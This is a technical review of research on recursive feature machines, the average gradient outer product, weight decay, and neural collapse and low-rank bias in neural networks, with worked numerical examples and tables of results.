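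The researchers compared linear RFM, with α = 1/2 and α = 1, to direct nuclear-norm minimization and to two- and three-layer linear networks trained by gradient descent. They left out α = 1/4 because it performs much like nuclear-norm minimization. Linear RFM with α = 1/2 needed the fewest observed entries, in some cases thousands fewer than the three-layer network or nuclear-norm minimization. For scale, a 200 × 200 matrix of rank 15 has 40,000 entries but only 5,775 free parameters. Linear RFM also did best when the researchers added noise to the observed entries of 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5.

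Linear RFM was also faster than the networks. With α = 1/2, it can compute M² by matrix multiplication, without a singular value decomposition. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix of rank 10 with a million observed entries, linear RFM took 559 seconds to reach the error threshold, compared with 1,779 seconds for the three-layer network and 5,095 seconds for the two-layer network.

The comparison with the networks may somewhat favour linear RFM, because the researchers tried seven values of its ridge penalty but trained the networks with settings from an earlier paper. This matters less for the comparison with nuclear-norm minimization, which has no such training settings.

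Minimizing the nuclear norm doesn't always find the lowest-rank matrix. For example, take a 3 × 3 matrix of ones and hide the four entries outside the first row and first column. Filling them with ones gives rank one and a nuclear norm of 3. Filling them with ½ lowers the nuclear norm to 2.83, so minimizing it gives ½. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe this solution as having rank three, but two of its rows are identical and its rank is two. They prove that linear RFM with α = 1 recovers the matrix of ones if it converges.

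A stronger push towards low rank can also make the solution diverge. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 0) and second row (?, 1). Its determinant is 1 whatever the missing entry is, so it can't have rank one, but its smaller singular value approaches zero as the missing entry grows. With α = 1 and almost any starting weights that mix the two columns, linear RFM makes the missing entry grow without bound, roughly as √(2t) after t rounds. Minimizing the nuclear norm would instead set the missing entry to zero.

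### Sparse regression

In sparse regression, linear RFM needed fewer examples with the gentler α = 1/4 than with α = 1/2 or α = 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used noiseless data with 1,000 or 2,000 input coordinates, of which only 5, 10 or 15 affected the target, with true coefficients between 0.5 and 1. With α = 1/4, linear RFM performed almost identically to minimizing the sum of absolute coefficients, as the theory predicts. Both needed fewer examples than a two-layer network with one weight per coordinate in each layer.

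The paper doesn't explain why the best α differs between the two tasks. In sparse regression, a likely reason is that a larger α makes early mistakes harder to undo. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, ten of them relevant, and 100 examples. The first fit shrinks each true coefficient to about a tenth of its size, so a coefficient of 0.5 becomes about 0.05. Random error in the irrelevant coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.023, so around 30 of them will exceed 0.05 in size by chance. With a large α, the next round penalizes the weak but relevant coordinate much more heavily than these 30, and it may never recover. With α = 1/4, the convex penalty leads to the same solution regardless of the first fit. It remains unclear why α = 1/4 didn't have the same advantage in matrix completion.

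### Nonlinear predictors

The fixed-point penalty, the equivalence with IRLS and the exact recursion all rely on the AGOP being ZᵀZ. The gradient of a nonlinear predictor varies with the input, so its AGOP depends on the whole data distribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that the recursion for separate directions then no longer follows and two summary matrices no longer determine the algorithm's path. The penalty, if any, that a nonlinear recursive feature machine minimizes is unknown.

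Repeated reweighting can also find relevant directions in some nonlinear problems. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied a kernel version that uses only the diagonal of the AGOP. With a linear kernel, the same data in every round and no rescaling of the weights, this version reduces exactly to IRLS. It corresponds to α = 1/2 because it multiplies each input coordinate by the square root of its average squared gradient.

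Later rounds do more in this nonlinear setting than in the exact linear theory. One target was x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, with 500 input coordinates, each +1 or −1. With few examples, the algorithm detected only x₁ and x₂ in its first fit, since these appear on their own. After reweighting, it also found x₃ and x₄, probably because once x₁ and x₂ have large weights, x₁x₂x₃ is about as easy to learn as a linear term in x₃, and finding x₃ then makes x₄ easier to find.

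Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of rounds is enough to learn such targets. If few coordinates matter and each new term adds at most k coordinates to those already found, about d^(k+δ) examples per round suffice, where δ can be any nonzero value between −1/2 and 1/2. The number of examples that ordinary kernel regression needs grows with the target's full degree, which is four here. The proof requires fresh data in every round and inputs that follow a simple distribution. In experiments with an easier target, extra rounds improved accuracy beyond what the theory explained, and they say they don't firmly understand why.

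When the relevant directions don't line up with the coordinates, the main theorem of *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* covers only the first kernel fit. The evidence that further rounds improve the predictions comes from experiments.

None of these results proves that repeated reweighting of a nonlinear predictor must end in low rank, and it does not always. Mallinar and colleagues trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic, and the features were not low-rank.

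## How does weight decay explain collapse and low rank?

Weight decay can explain both within-class collapse and low-rank weights without the AGOP. Training with weight decay favors the smallest weights that fit the labels well. In a simplified model of a network's last layer, these weights produce full neural collapse. When the model includes more layers, the smallest weights still merge the examples of each class, but their rank can fall below the number of classes.

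### Collapse when the features are free

The unconstrained features model treats the features that enter the last layer as numbers that training can adjust directly, as if the earlier layers could send any image to any point. Let the columns of H be the features of N training examples, with n examples in each of C classes. W is the last layer's weight matrix and Y holds the one-hot labels. With the squared loss, the model minimizes

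‖WH − Y‖²/(2N) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖².

For any fixed W, each example's optimal feature vector h separately minimizes ‖Wh − y‖²/(2N) + (λ_H/2)‖h‖². This ridge regression has exactly one solution, which depends only on the label y, so the features show within-class collapse, with all examples of a class getting the same h.

The penalty also determines the geometry of the class means. The minimum penalty over all pairs W and H with product Z is √(λ_W λ_H) times the nuclear norm of Z, so the best Z is Y with its singular values soft-thresholded. Because Y has C equal singular values, thresholding shrinks them all by the same amount, and Z is a multiple of Y. The H that minimizes the penalty then satisfies HᵀH ∝ YᵀY, so the class means are orthogonal and equally long. The only exception is a penalty so strong that it sets everything to zero.

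Gradient descent can also reach this solution easily. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that every global optimum of the model is collapsed, and every other critical point is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. With cross-entropy, one layer may not even need weight decay. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that gradient descent in infinitely small steps converges to neural collapse without it. The proof requires a special initialization and a number of classes that is a power of two.

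### How depth changes the penalty

Suppose a network has to produce the number s by multiplying L weights. The sum of the squared weights is smallest when they are all equal to s^(1/L), and it is then L·s^(2/L). If the network has to produce a matrix A = W_L…W_1, it can treat each singular direction of A as a separate chain of this kind. The smallest total squared size of the weights is

L [s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …],

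where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of A. Weight decay on the separate layers therefore acts as a penalty on the singular values of their product, raised to the power 2/L.

The following table shows the sum in brackets for three matrices whose squared singular values all add up to 10:

| Layers L | Power 2/L | Ten singular values of 1 | Five of √2 | One of √10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
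| 2 | 1 | 10 | 7.07 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 10 | 5.95 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 1/10 | 10 | 5.18 | 1.12 |

The penalty doesn't depend on the rank with one layer, but with four layers, halving the number of directions lowers it by about 40 per cent. In very deep networks, every non-zero singular value contributes about 1 regardless of its size, so the sum approaches the rank. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) makes this precise by expanding the full penalty for large L. The leading term is L times the rank, and the next is twice the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero singular values.

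Linear RFM has the same penalties, with α = 1/4 corresponding to two layers and α = 3/8 to four. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) notes that the penalty is not convex beyond two layers, so training can end in different local minima.

The formula is exact only for linear layers. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks, but only for the stage of training after each example's pattern of active units has stopped changing.

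### Two layers or two classes

The deep unconstrained features model keeps the network's last L weight matrices, with a ReLU between consecutive matrices, and treats only the features entering the first matrix as free. It penalizes the squared norms of those features and all L matrices.

Full deep neural collapse is optimal in this model in two cases. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) covers L = 2, and *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) covers two classes at any depth.

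With two classes, the network can hardly lower the rank. Features that have passed through a ReLU are non-negative, so if they have rank one, both classes lie on the same ray from the origin. Every later ReLU layer keeps them on a common ray, so the network can't output (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other.

With linear layers and the squared loss, full collapse is optimal for any number of classes. The labels have rank C, and a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, so every layer must have rank at least C to fit them. A ReLU removes this constraint because it can raise the rank.

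### A cheaper solution for ten classes

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, used this property of the ReLU to construct a solution that beats deep neural collapse. They named it the strongly regular graph solution after the graph that describes it.

We can name ten classes after the ten pairs of different numbers from 1 to 5: 12, 13, and so on up to 45. The intermediate layers then need only five kinds of unit, one for each number, and each unit is active for the four classes whose names contain its number. These features have rank five, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are non-negative.

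The last hidden layer has a unit for every class. The unit for class 12 computes

(x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − x₁ − x₂)/2,

which is −1 for class 12 itself, 0 for the six classes that share one number with it, and 1 for the three classes that share none. The resulting 10 × 10 table still has rank five. The ReLU then changes every −1 to 0, which raises the rank to ten, and the final linear layer can reproduce all ten labels exactly.

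The lower rank reduces the squared size of the intermediate layers but requires some larger entries, so whether it reduces the total depends on depth. To fit the labels exactly, deep neural collapse needs an average squared size of 10 per matrix, counting the free features as a matrix. With the best scale for each layer, the strongly regular graph solution needs about 10.6 for L = 2, 9.2 for L = 3 and 8.2 for L = 4.

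Súkeník and colleagues proved that their solution has a lower loss than deep neural collapse if L = 3 and there are at least 10 classes, or if L ≥ 4 and there are at least 6 classes. The proof requires every layer to have at least as many units as there are classes. When the number of classes C equals r(r − 1)/2 for some integer r, the intermediate layers have rank r, which grows like √(2C). The rank is 10 for 45 classes and 45 for 990 classes. The ratio of the solution's loss to that of deep neural collapse is at most of order C^(−(L−3)/(2(L+1))), so its advantage grows with the number of classes when L > 3.

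The theorem doesn't show that this solution is the best. Numerical experiments also produced solutions that beat deep neural collapse with as few as three classes for L ≥ 4, and seven for L = 3.

The class means in this solution are neither orthogonal nor equally spaced. In the intermediate layers, classes that share a number are 60 degrees apart, and classes that share none are 90 degrees apart. In the last hidden layer, after the ReLU, these angles are about 70.5 and 90 degrees. The low-rank solution therefore violates NC2 even in the last hidden layer, where researchers first observed NC2.

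Within-class collapse is compatible with low rank, and Súkeník and colleagues proved that it occurs in the last layer at every optimum of the deep model. If two examples of a class had different features there, one could reduce the problem to one example per class and keep either of the two, with the same weights and an equally good result. The gradient with respect to the last weight matrix must be zero in both cases, which is possible only if the two feature vectors are equal. For earlier layers, the paper proves only an approximate version with a slightly smoothed ReLU, but all the experiments ended with within-class collapse.

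### Measured ranks

Súkeník and colleagues then trained the model itself and real networks, always with ten classes, for which full collapse would give rank 10:

| Setting | Rank of the class means |
|---|---|
| Free features, L = 4 | 5 to 8 |
| ResNet-20 with a four-layer head on CIFAR-10, penalty as in the model | 5 to 6 |
| ResNet-20 with a five-layer head on CIFAR-10, ordinary weight decay | 8 to 9 |
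| ResNet-20 with a five-layer head on MNIST, ordinary weight decay | 5 to 7 |

The first two rows describe all intermediate layers, which always had the same rank within a run. The CIFAR-10 range in the third row is for the third layer of the head. Gradient descent sometimes found the strongly regular graph solution exactly, including in an MNIST network with ordinary weight decay.

This is good evidence that low-rank solutions occur in practice, though the settings favoured them. The last two rows used weight decay of 0.08 and 0.04, which the researchers describe as large. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below ten only when weight decay was high. In the model, stronger weight decay lowered the rank, and very weak weight decay sometimes led to full collapse. Wide layers also made full collapse more likely, so widening the model could lead to a higher final loss.

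### Why full collapse still appears

If deep neural collapse is not optimal, something else must explain why it appears so often. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) looked for an explanation in the shape of the loss, mainly studying the deep model with linear layers and cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy allows lower ranks than the squared loss because the network only has to give the correct class the highest score, not reproduce the labels. For example, one can divide ten classes into five pairs and give each example a score of 1 for its own class, −1 for the other class in its pair, and 0 for the rest. This score matrix has rank five. Rank two is enough if the classes sit at different points on a circle and each score is the inner product of two of these points. Garrod and Keating proved that, with weak enough weight decay and enough layers,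 all but at most two singular values of the optimal score matrix are zero or shrink at least exponentially with depth, relative to the size of the whole matrix.

Training can still stop at full collapse. For weak weight decay, Garrod and Keating found collapsed critical points where the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so these points are either local minima or saddles that are hard to escape. This differs from the one-layer model, where the loss at every saddle curves downwards in at least one direction.

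Width also makes collapsed solutions more common. A solution with r directions can place them anywhere in each layer's d-dimensional feature space, so its number of free parameters per layer grows roughly as rd. For ten classes, full collapse with cross-entropy uses nine directions and the paired solution uses five. In wide networks, the set of collapsed solutions therefore has up to 9/5 times as many dimensions as the set of paired solutions. The difference in loss between them also disappears as weight decay approaches zero, so gradient descent is pushed less toward the lower rank.

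Garrod and Keating offer this argument as a heuristic because it counts solutions and doesn't follow the path of training. Their experiments are consistent with it. Full collapse became more likely as networks got wider, and tended to as weight decay got weaker.

### Depth without weight decay

Two years later, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, removed weight decay from the deep linear model and still found a preference for low rank. With cross-entropy and without weight decay, the weights keep growing. The long-run outcome depends on which arrangement of weights of a given size has the largest margin, which is the gap between the correct score and the next highest.

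Low-rank matrices are better at passing on size. If a matrix has squared size 1 and r equal singular values, each of them is 1/√r. Multiplying L + 1 such matrices with matching directions gives a product of size r^(−L/2). For L = 4, this is 1/81 with nine directions but 1/4 with two. Against this, full collapse separates the classes best for scores of a given size. Combining the two effects for ten classes gives these margins, relative to full collapse:

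| L | Full collapse (rank 9) | Five pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.7 | 149 |

With one layer, full collapse is the best arrangement. With two or four, the pairs are better than full collapse, and with ten, the circle is by far the best. Garrod and colleagues proved that evenly spaced points on a circle are optimal in the limit of infinite depth, among collapsed solutions with features of equal length and a positive semi-definite score matrix. These arrangements are called softmax codes, and researchers had previously found them in networks whose last layer is too narrow for full collapse.

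The preference for low rank also appears early in training. When a singular value a of the score matrix is small, it grows at a rate of roughly a^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 4 the exponent is 1.6, so if one singular value is twice as large as another, it grows about three times as fast and the ratio between them widens. With L = 1 the exponent is 1, and a smaller correction term brings the values closer together. The exact equations again require the special initialization, but simulations with small random weights behaved similarly.

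Large width counteracts this effect. In a wide network with small random weights, the first change in the scores is nearly the same in all C − 1 directions, so there is little difference for training to amplify. The network can then be close to full collapse when the early phase ends, and full collapse is stable once the scores are large enough.

Garrod and colleagues tested these predictions with ResNet-20 and a ReLU head on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective rank of the scores, which counts small singular values only partially, fell as the head became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, a lower effective rank was loosely associated with worse test accuracy. Low rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these networks have found a better rule.

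### Low rank from the training updates

The arguments so far compare finished solutions, but Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, studied what SGD adds to the weights and what weight decay removes. With learning rate μ and a penalty of λ times the squared size of the weights, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ and subtracts a gradient. In a fully connected layer, one example's gradient is an outer product, which has rank one, so the gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B.

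After n steps, the older weights have shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ, and the rest of the matrix has rank at most nB. If the size of the weights has settled, the matrix is therefore within a relative error ε of one with rank

B log(2/ε)/(2μλ).

For convolutional layers, this bound also includes a factor for the number of image patches.

The formula predicts lower rank for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Galanti and colleagues confirmed all three trends in ResNet-18 and several other architectures. Without weight decay, the batch size had little effect on the rank.

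The bound is numerically very loose. With a batch size of 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and an error of 10 per cent, it is about 3.8 million, so it doesn't restrict the rank of a layer of width 512. Galanti and colleagues chose a batch size of 6, a much larger weight decay and a width of 10,000 to show that the bound can fall below the width, but they still had to allow an error of at least 30 per cent. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) reports a stronger bound. Galanti and colleagues' argument also doesn't involve the labels, so it can't explain why the rank should be close to the number of classes.

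Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) connected the rank of the weight matrices to the number of classes, C, in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*. At a critical point of a loss with weight decay, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the unpenalized loss, so each weight matrix is a multiple of the unpenalized loss's gradient with respect to that matrix. That gradient is a sum of one outer product per example. If all examples of a class have the same label and the same input features at a layer, their outer products are identical, so the gradient and the weight matrix have rank at most C.

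Real classes collapse only approximately, so the theorem bounds the distance from a weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank at most C. The distance is at most (M/λ)V, where V is the variation within classes in any earlier layer and M measures how sharply the gradient bends as the features change. In experiments with four-layer networks trained on ten artificial clusters, the weights came closer to rank ten as the clusters became tighter or weight decay became stronger. M depends on the trained weights, so the bound is hard to compute before training.

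In this theorem, collapse in one layer causes low rank in later layers, not the other way around. The theorem also allows ranks below C. Zangrando and colleagues proved separately that within-class collapse in all layers is optimal, but one of their conditions excludes ranks below that of the labels. They expect lower-rank optima to be rare, but experiments by Súkeník and colleagues suggest that such optima are common with strong weight decay.

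### Different predictions about rank

The AGOP argument and the deep weight-decay models both predict within-class collapse and low rank, but they disagree about how low the rank is:

| Model | Rank with 10 classes | Rank with 990 classes | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear exact fit, multiplied by the root of its AGOP | 10 | 990 | orthogonal |
| One-layer unconstrained features, squared loss | 10 | 990 | orthogonal |
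| Strongly regular graph solution, intermediate layers | 5 | 45 | unequal angles |
| Cross-entropy, very deep linear model | 2 | 2 | evenly spaced on a circle |

The difference arises because a predictor in the linear AGOP argument, as in Deep RFM, fits all C labels directly from each layer's features and so needs C directions, whereas a hidden layer in an ordinary network only has to pass on enough information for later ReLU layers to separate the classes. Five directions can be enough for ten classes.

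The measured ranks of 5 to 9 favour the weight-decay models, at least when weight decay is strong. The class-mean geometry is also missing from the intermediate layers of the networks that Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues trained with SGD, which supports the same models. But those networks probably had no weight decay, so the implicit effect of depth may explain them better, even though the 2026 analysis covers cross-entropy and the networks were trained with the squared loss.

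Ranks below C are consistent with the neural feature ansatz. The AGOP at a layer's input never has a higher rank than the layer's weights, so both can have rank five in the same network. But ranks below C do show that the linear exact fit poorly predicts the geometry of the class means in trained networks.

### The data and the earlier layers

The weight-decay models have their own serious gap because they leave out the images. The one-layer model therefore predicts the same collapse for correct labels as for randomly shuffled ones. The penalty on the features is also only a substitute for penalizing the weights of the real layers that produce them.

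The models therefore can't explain how variation within a class disappears across a network's layers. Tirer and Bruna noted in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* that their two-layer model has orthogonal collapse at both feature levels at once, whereas trained networks have it only in the deepest features. The AGOP experiments, by contrast, measure which operation in each layer reduces the variation.

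Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, closed part of the gap by proving collapse for a whole network trained on actual data. Their network ends in at least two linear layers. Once it fits the labels, the last weight matrix gives all examples of a class the same output, so any differences between the vectors it receives for those examples must lie in directions that it maps to zero. Weight decay balances consecutive linear layers, which means that the second-to-last matrix produces outputs only in directions orthogonal to those, so no differences can remain.

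They proved that gradient descent with weight decay reaches this state. It first fits the data, and the layers then become balanced over a time proportional to 1/λ. The proof requires a very wide first layer, with at least as many units as training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU. It establishes collapse only in the features entering the last layer.

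Jacot and colleagues also found that adding linear layers brings the class means closer to orthogonal. They used the squared loss, so the linear layers need all C directions to fit the labels, and balanced layers share the stretching equally. If the strongest direction of their product is 16 times as strong as the weakest, the ratio in each layer is 2 with four layers and about 1.4 with eight, so extra linear layers even out the directions. This is consistent with the tendency of deep models toward low rank, because extra ReLU layers allow the network to use fewer directions.

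Residual connections also seem to change the effect of depth. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) took the data into account and proved that the global optima of ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the collapse tightens as depth grows. This is the opposite of what happens to full collapse in the plain deep model. A likely reason is that residual blocks can pass on all C directions without using any weights, so a high rank no longer adds to the weight decay penalty in every layer. The result doesn't show that training reaches these optima.

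## Is the gradient outer product a rival to regularization?

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) and weight decay lead to different predictions about the rank of ordinary classifiers, but they coincide as explanations in linear networks. There, balanced training gives an exact relation between each layer's weight Gram matrix and the AGOP, and reweighting by the AGOP produces the same predictor as weight decay. In nonlinear networks, weight decay implies a different identity for the weight Gram matrix, which usually resembles the neural feature ansatz but sometimes contradicts it.

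### The exact ansatz in linear networks

Take a network of L linear layers, f(x) = W_L…W₁x. The gradient at the input of layer l depends only on that layer and the later ones, so the AGOP there is

AGOP_l = W_lᵀ…W_LᵀW_L…W_l.

If neighbouring layers are balanced, so that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ, the argument for two layers extends to any depth. We can replace W_LᵀW_L in the middle of the product with W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, which turns the four innermost factors into (W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1})². The same step one layer earlier gives (W_{L−2}ᵀW_{L−2})³, and continuing down to layer l gives

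AGOP_l = (W_lᵀW_l)^(L−l+1).

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved in their paper on linear recursive feature machines that the weight Gram matrix of layer l equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/(L−l+1). In the last layer, the exponent is 1 and the equation holds for any weights, trained or not.

Apart from the network's linearity, this derivation uses only balancedness. Gradient descent in infinitely small steps preserves balancedness because the gradients of neighbouring layers satisfy

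W_{l+1}ᵀ(dW_{l+1}/dt) = (dW_l/dt)W_lᵀ.

As a result, the difference between W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} and W_lW_lᵀ stays constant during training. If the initial weights are small, this difference becomes negligible once the weights have grown. Weight decay instead shrinks it toward zero from any starting point, in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time.

Tansley and colleagues used this fact to prove that, with weight decay, the first layer approaches the exact ansatz even when the weights start unbalanced. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks like e^(−2λt/L), which is slower in deeper networks. With λ = 0.01, the imbalance falls to 1 per cent of its initial value by t = 230, but the bound for five layers doesn't fall to 1 per cent until t = 1,150. In one experiment with five linear layers followed by a ReLU, the cosine similarity between the two matrices rose from 0.915 before training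 to 1.000 afterwards. The high starting value is another reason to treat a high similarity as weak evidence on its own.

Balancedness also limits rank. Adjacent balanced layers have equal rank, and the last layer of a classifier has only C rows, one per class. Every layer of a balanced linear classifier therefore has rank at most C, even before training. A theorem that assumes balanced initial weights also assumes low rank, whereas weight decay produces low rank from ordinary random weights.

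### Depth and the exponent

For α below 1/2, linear RFM penalizes the predictor's singular values raised to the power 2 − 4α, and a linear network of depth L with the smallest possible weights penalizes them raised to the power 2/L. The two penalties agree if

L = 1/(1 − 2α).

The formula gives two layers for α = 1/4 and ten for α = 0.45, and the depth goes to infinity as α approaches 1/2.

The exact ansatz explains this match. In a balanced network, let M be the product of all the layers except the last. Then MᵀM = (W₁ᵀW₁)^(L−1), while the AGOP at the input is (W₁ᵀW₁)^L. Up to a rotation, M is therefore the AGOP to the power (L−1)/(2L), which is the α that corresponds to depth L. So the reweighting matrix in linear RFM transforms the input as the first L − 1 layers of a balanced network do, up to that rotation.

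Radhakrishnan and colleagues also built a version of linear RFM with a separate reweighting matrix for each layer. It trains only the last layer and sets the others to powers of their AGOPs, with the exponents that the exact ansatz implies. With L reweighting matrices, its fixed points have the same penalty as a linear network of depth L + 1.

With α = 1/4 and a ridge penalty, the agreement extends to the predictor. A two-layer linear network with weight decay minimizes the objective that Cheng and colleagues derived for linear RFM, without the smoothing. Here AGOP reweighting is a way to solve the weight-decay problem, and no experiment on the finished predictor could show whether AGOP reweighting or weight decay produced it.

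The agreement holds less reliably for networks trained without weight decay, because gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest weights. In sparse regression, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that three-layer networks with one weight per coordinate needed over a million passes through the data when they started near zero. With larger initial weights, the networks performed much worse, and their performance was closer to that of minimizing the sum of squared coefficients, which doesn't favour sparsity. Linear RFM applies its penalty explicitly, so it depends less on the starting point.

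### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a relation that also holds for nonlinear networks. Let hᵢ be the input to a layer W on example i, and let qᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. When training with weight decay has converged, the total gradient with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

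WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (Wᵀqᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

By the chain rule, Wᵀqᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, so

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇_hℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT), and the right-hand side is the FACT matrix. Like the AGOP, it is a sum of outer products, but it pairs the gradient of the loss with the features, whereas the AGOP pairs the gradient of the output with itself. FACT also has no exponent to choose and no unknown constant of proportionality.

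For example, suppose a network f(x) = awx with weights a and w is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 1, using the loss (f − 1)²/2 and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training can converge to a = w with w² = 0.9, where the output is 0.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is then −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09, and dividing it by −λ gives 0.9, which equals w². The AGOP is 0.81, and its square root is also 0.9.

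FACT also holds at the critical point a = w = 0, where both sides are zero. Because it holds at every critical point, good or bad, we can't use it to predict which features a network will learn.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the two relations in ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0001. At the end of training, the weight Gram matrix generally correlated more strongly with the FACT matrix than with the AGOP. The theorem guarantees that the FACT matrix matches the weight Gram matrix perfectly at convergence, so this result mainly confirms that training had come close to converging. In deep linear networks, the FACT matrix had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the weight Gram matrix at every depth tested, while the AGOP had to be raised to the power 1/L to match.

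### Why the two usually agree

Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the usual success of the ansatz by comparing the two matrices in a kernel predictor. The kernel has the form k(xᵀMz), where M = WᵀW reweights the inputs, and αᵢ is now the vector of fitted coefficients for example i. Both matrices are then sums over all pairs of training examples:

AGOP = Σᵢⱼ τᵢⱼ MxᵢαᵢᵀαⱼxⱼᵀM

FACT · M = Σᵢⱼ k′ᵢⱼ MxᵢαᵢᵀαⱼxⱼᵀM

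The only difference is in the factors τᵢⱼ and k′ᵢⱼ, both of which measure how similar two examples are after reweighting. The factor k′ᵢⱼ is the slope of the kernel function at xᵢᵀMxⱼ, so it compares the two examples directly. The factor τᵢⱼ compares them indirectly, by averaging the product k′ₗᵢk′ₗⱼ over all training examples l.

If the factors are proportional, the AGOP is proportional to FACT · M. At convergence, FACT equals M, so the AGOP is proportional to M². M is therefore proportional to the square root of the AGOP, which is the ansatz with its usual exponent of 1/2. For a linear kernel, both factors equal 1 and the result is exact.

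For other kernels, the factors k′ and τ need not be proportional. Suppose k(t) = eᵗ and the reweighted data consist of two equally large classes, each collapsed to a single point, with the two points at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other. Then k′ is 2.7 times as large for two examples of the same class as for two of different classes, but τ is only 1.5 times as large. The two matrices can still be very similar. In this example, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 if the labels are one-hot, the ridge penalty is negligible, and the vectors Mx for the two classes are orthogonal and equally long. The similarity is this high because pairs from the same class dominate both sums.

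Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the factors on addition modulo 61, using a recursive feature machine that updates M with the FACT matrix instead of the AGOP. A straight line fitted the relationship between τ and k′ well (R² = 0.987). They don't report the same check on image data.

The new recursive feature machine also performed about as well as the original. On 120 tabular datasets, its average accuracy was 85.2 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for the AGOP version and 83.7 per cent for kernel regression without feature learning. Both versions found the relevant coordinates in sparse parity problems, where the label depends on the product of a few coordinates, and both learned modular addition, though with different feature matrices. The AGOP is therefore not the only good choice for learning features.

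### A case where they disagree

FACT and the ansatz can also give almost opposite answers. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used the target

y = δx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with δ = 0.02,

and a two-layer network whose units square their inputs. Nearly every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0). The rest, one in 100,000, had coordinates drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2.

At the common input, the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The AGOP averages over the data, so its diagonal entries are about 0.0004 for x₁ and x₂ but only about 0.00002 for x₃ and x₄. The rare inputs have steep gradients along x₃ and x₄, but they are too rare to contribute much to the average.

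The weights are largest in the other two coordinates, x₃ and x₄. The network has to represent both terms to fit all the data, and weight decay makes it do so with small weights. In this network, the smallest weights that produce a term of size s contribute to the weight Gram matrix in proportion to s^(2/3). The term x₃x₄ is 50 times as large as the other term, so the entries for x₃ and x₄ are about 14 times as large as those for x₁ and x₂. How often each kind of input occurs makes no difference, as long as the network fits both.

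After a million training steps, the weight Gram matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the FACT matrix and less than 0.068 with the AGOP. Raising the AGOP to a different positive power wouldn't fix the mismatch, because a positive power never reverses the order of the eigenvalues. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that, for any exponent, suitable settings of this example make the correlation between the Gram matrix and the AGOP power arbitrarily close to zero.

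The dataset is very artificial, since 99,999 out of 100,000 inputs are drawn from a single point. A counterexample by Tansley and colleagues uses a more ordinary distribution, but the ansatz fails less badly there. Their target is the sum of the positive parts of x₁ and x₂, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. Two ReLU units represent it exactly, and their weight Gram matrix is the identity. The AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, so no power of it is proportional to the identity, and the ansatz does not hold exactly. It is still a good approximation, since the cosine similarity between the identity and the square root of the AGOP is 0.97.

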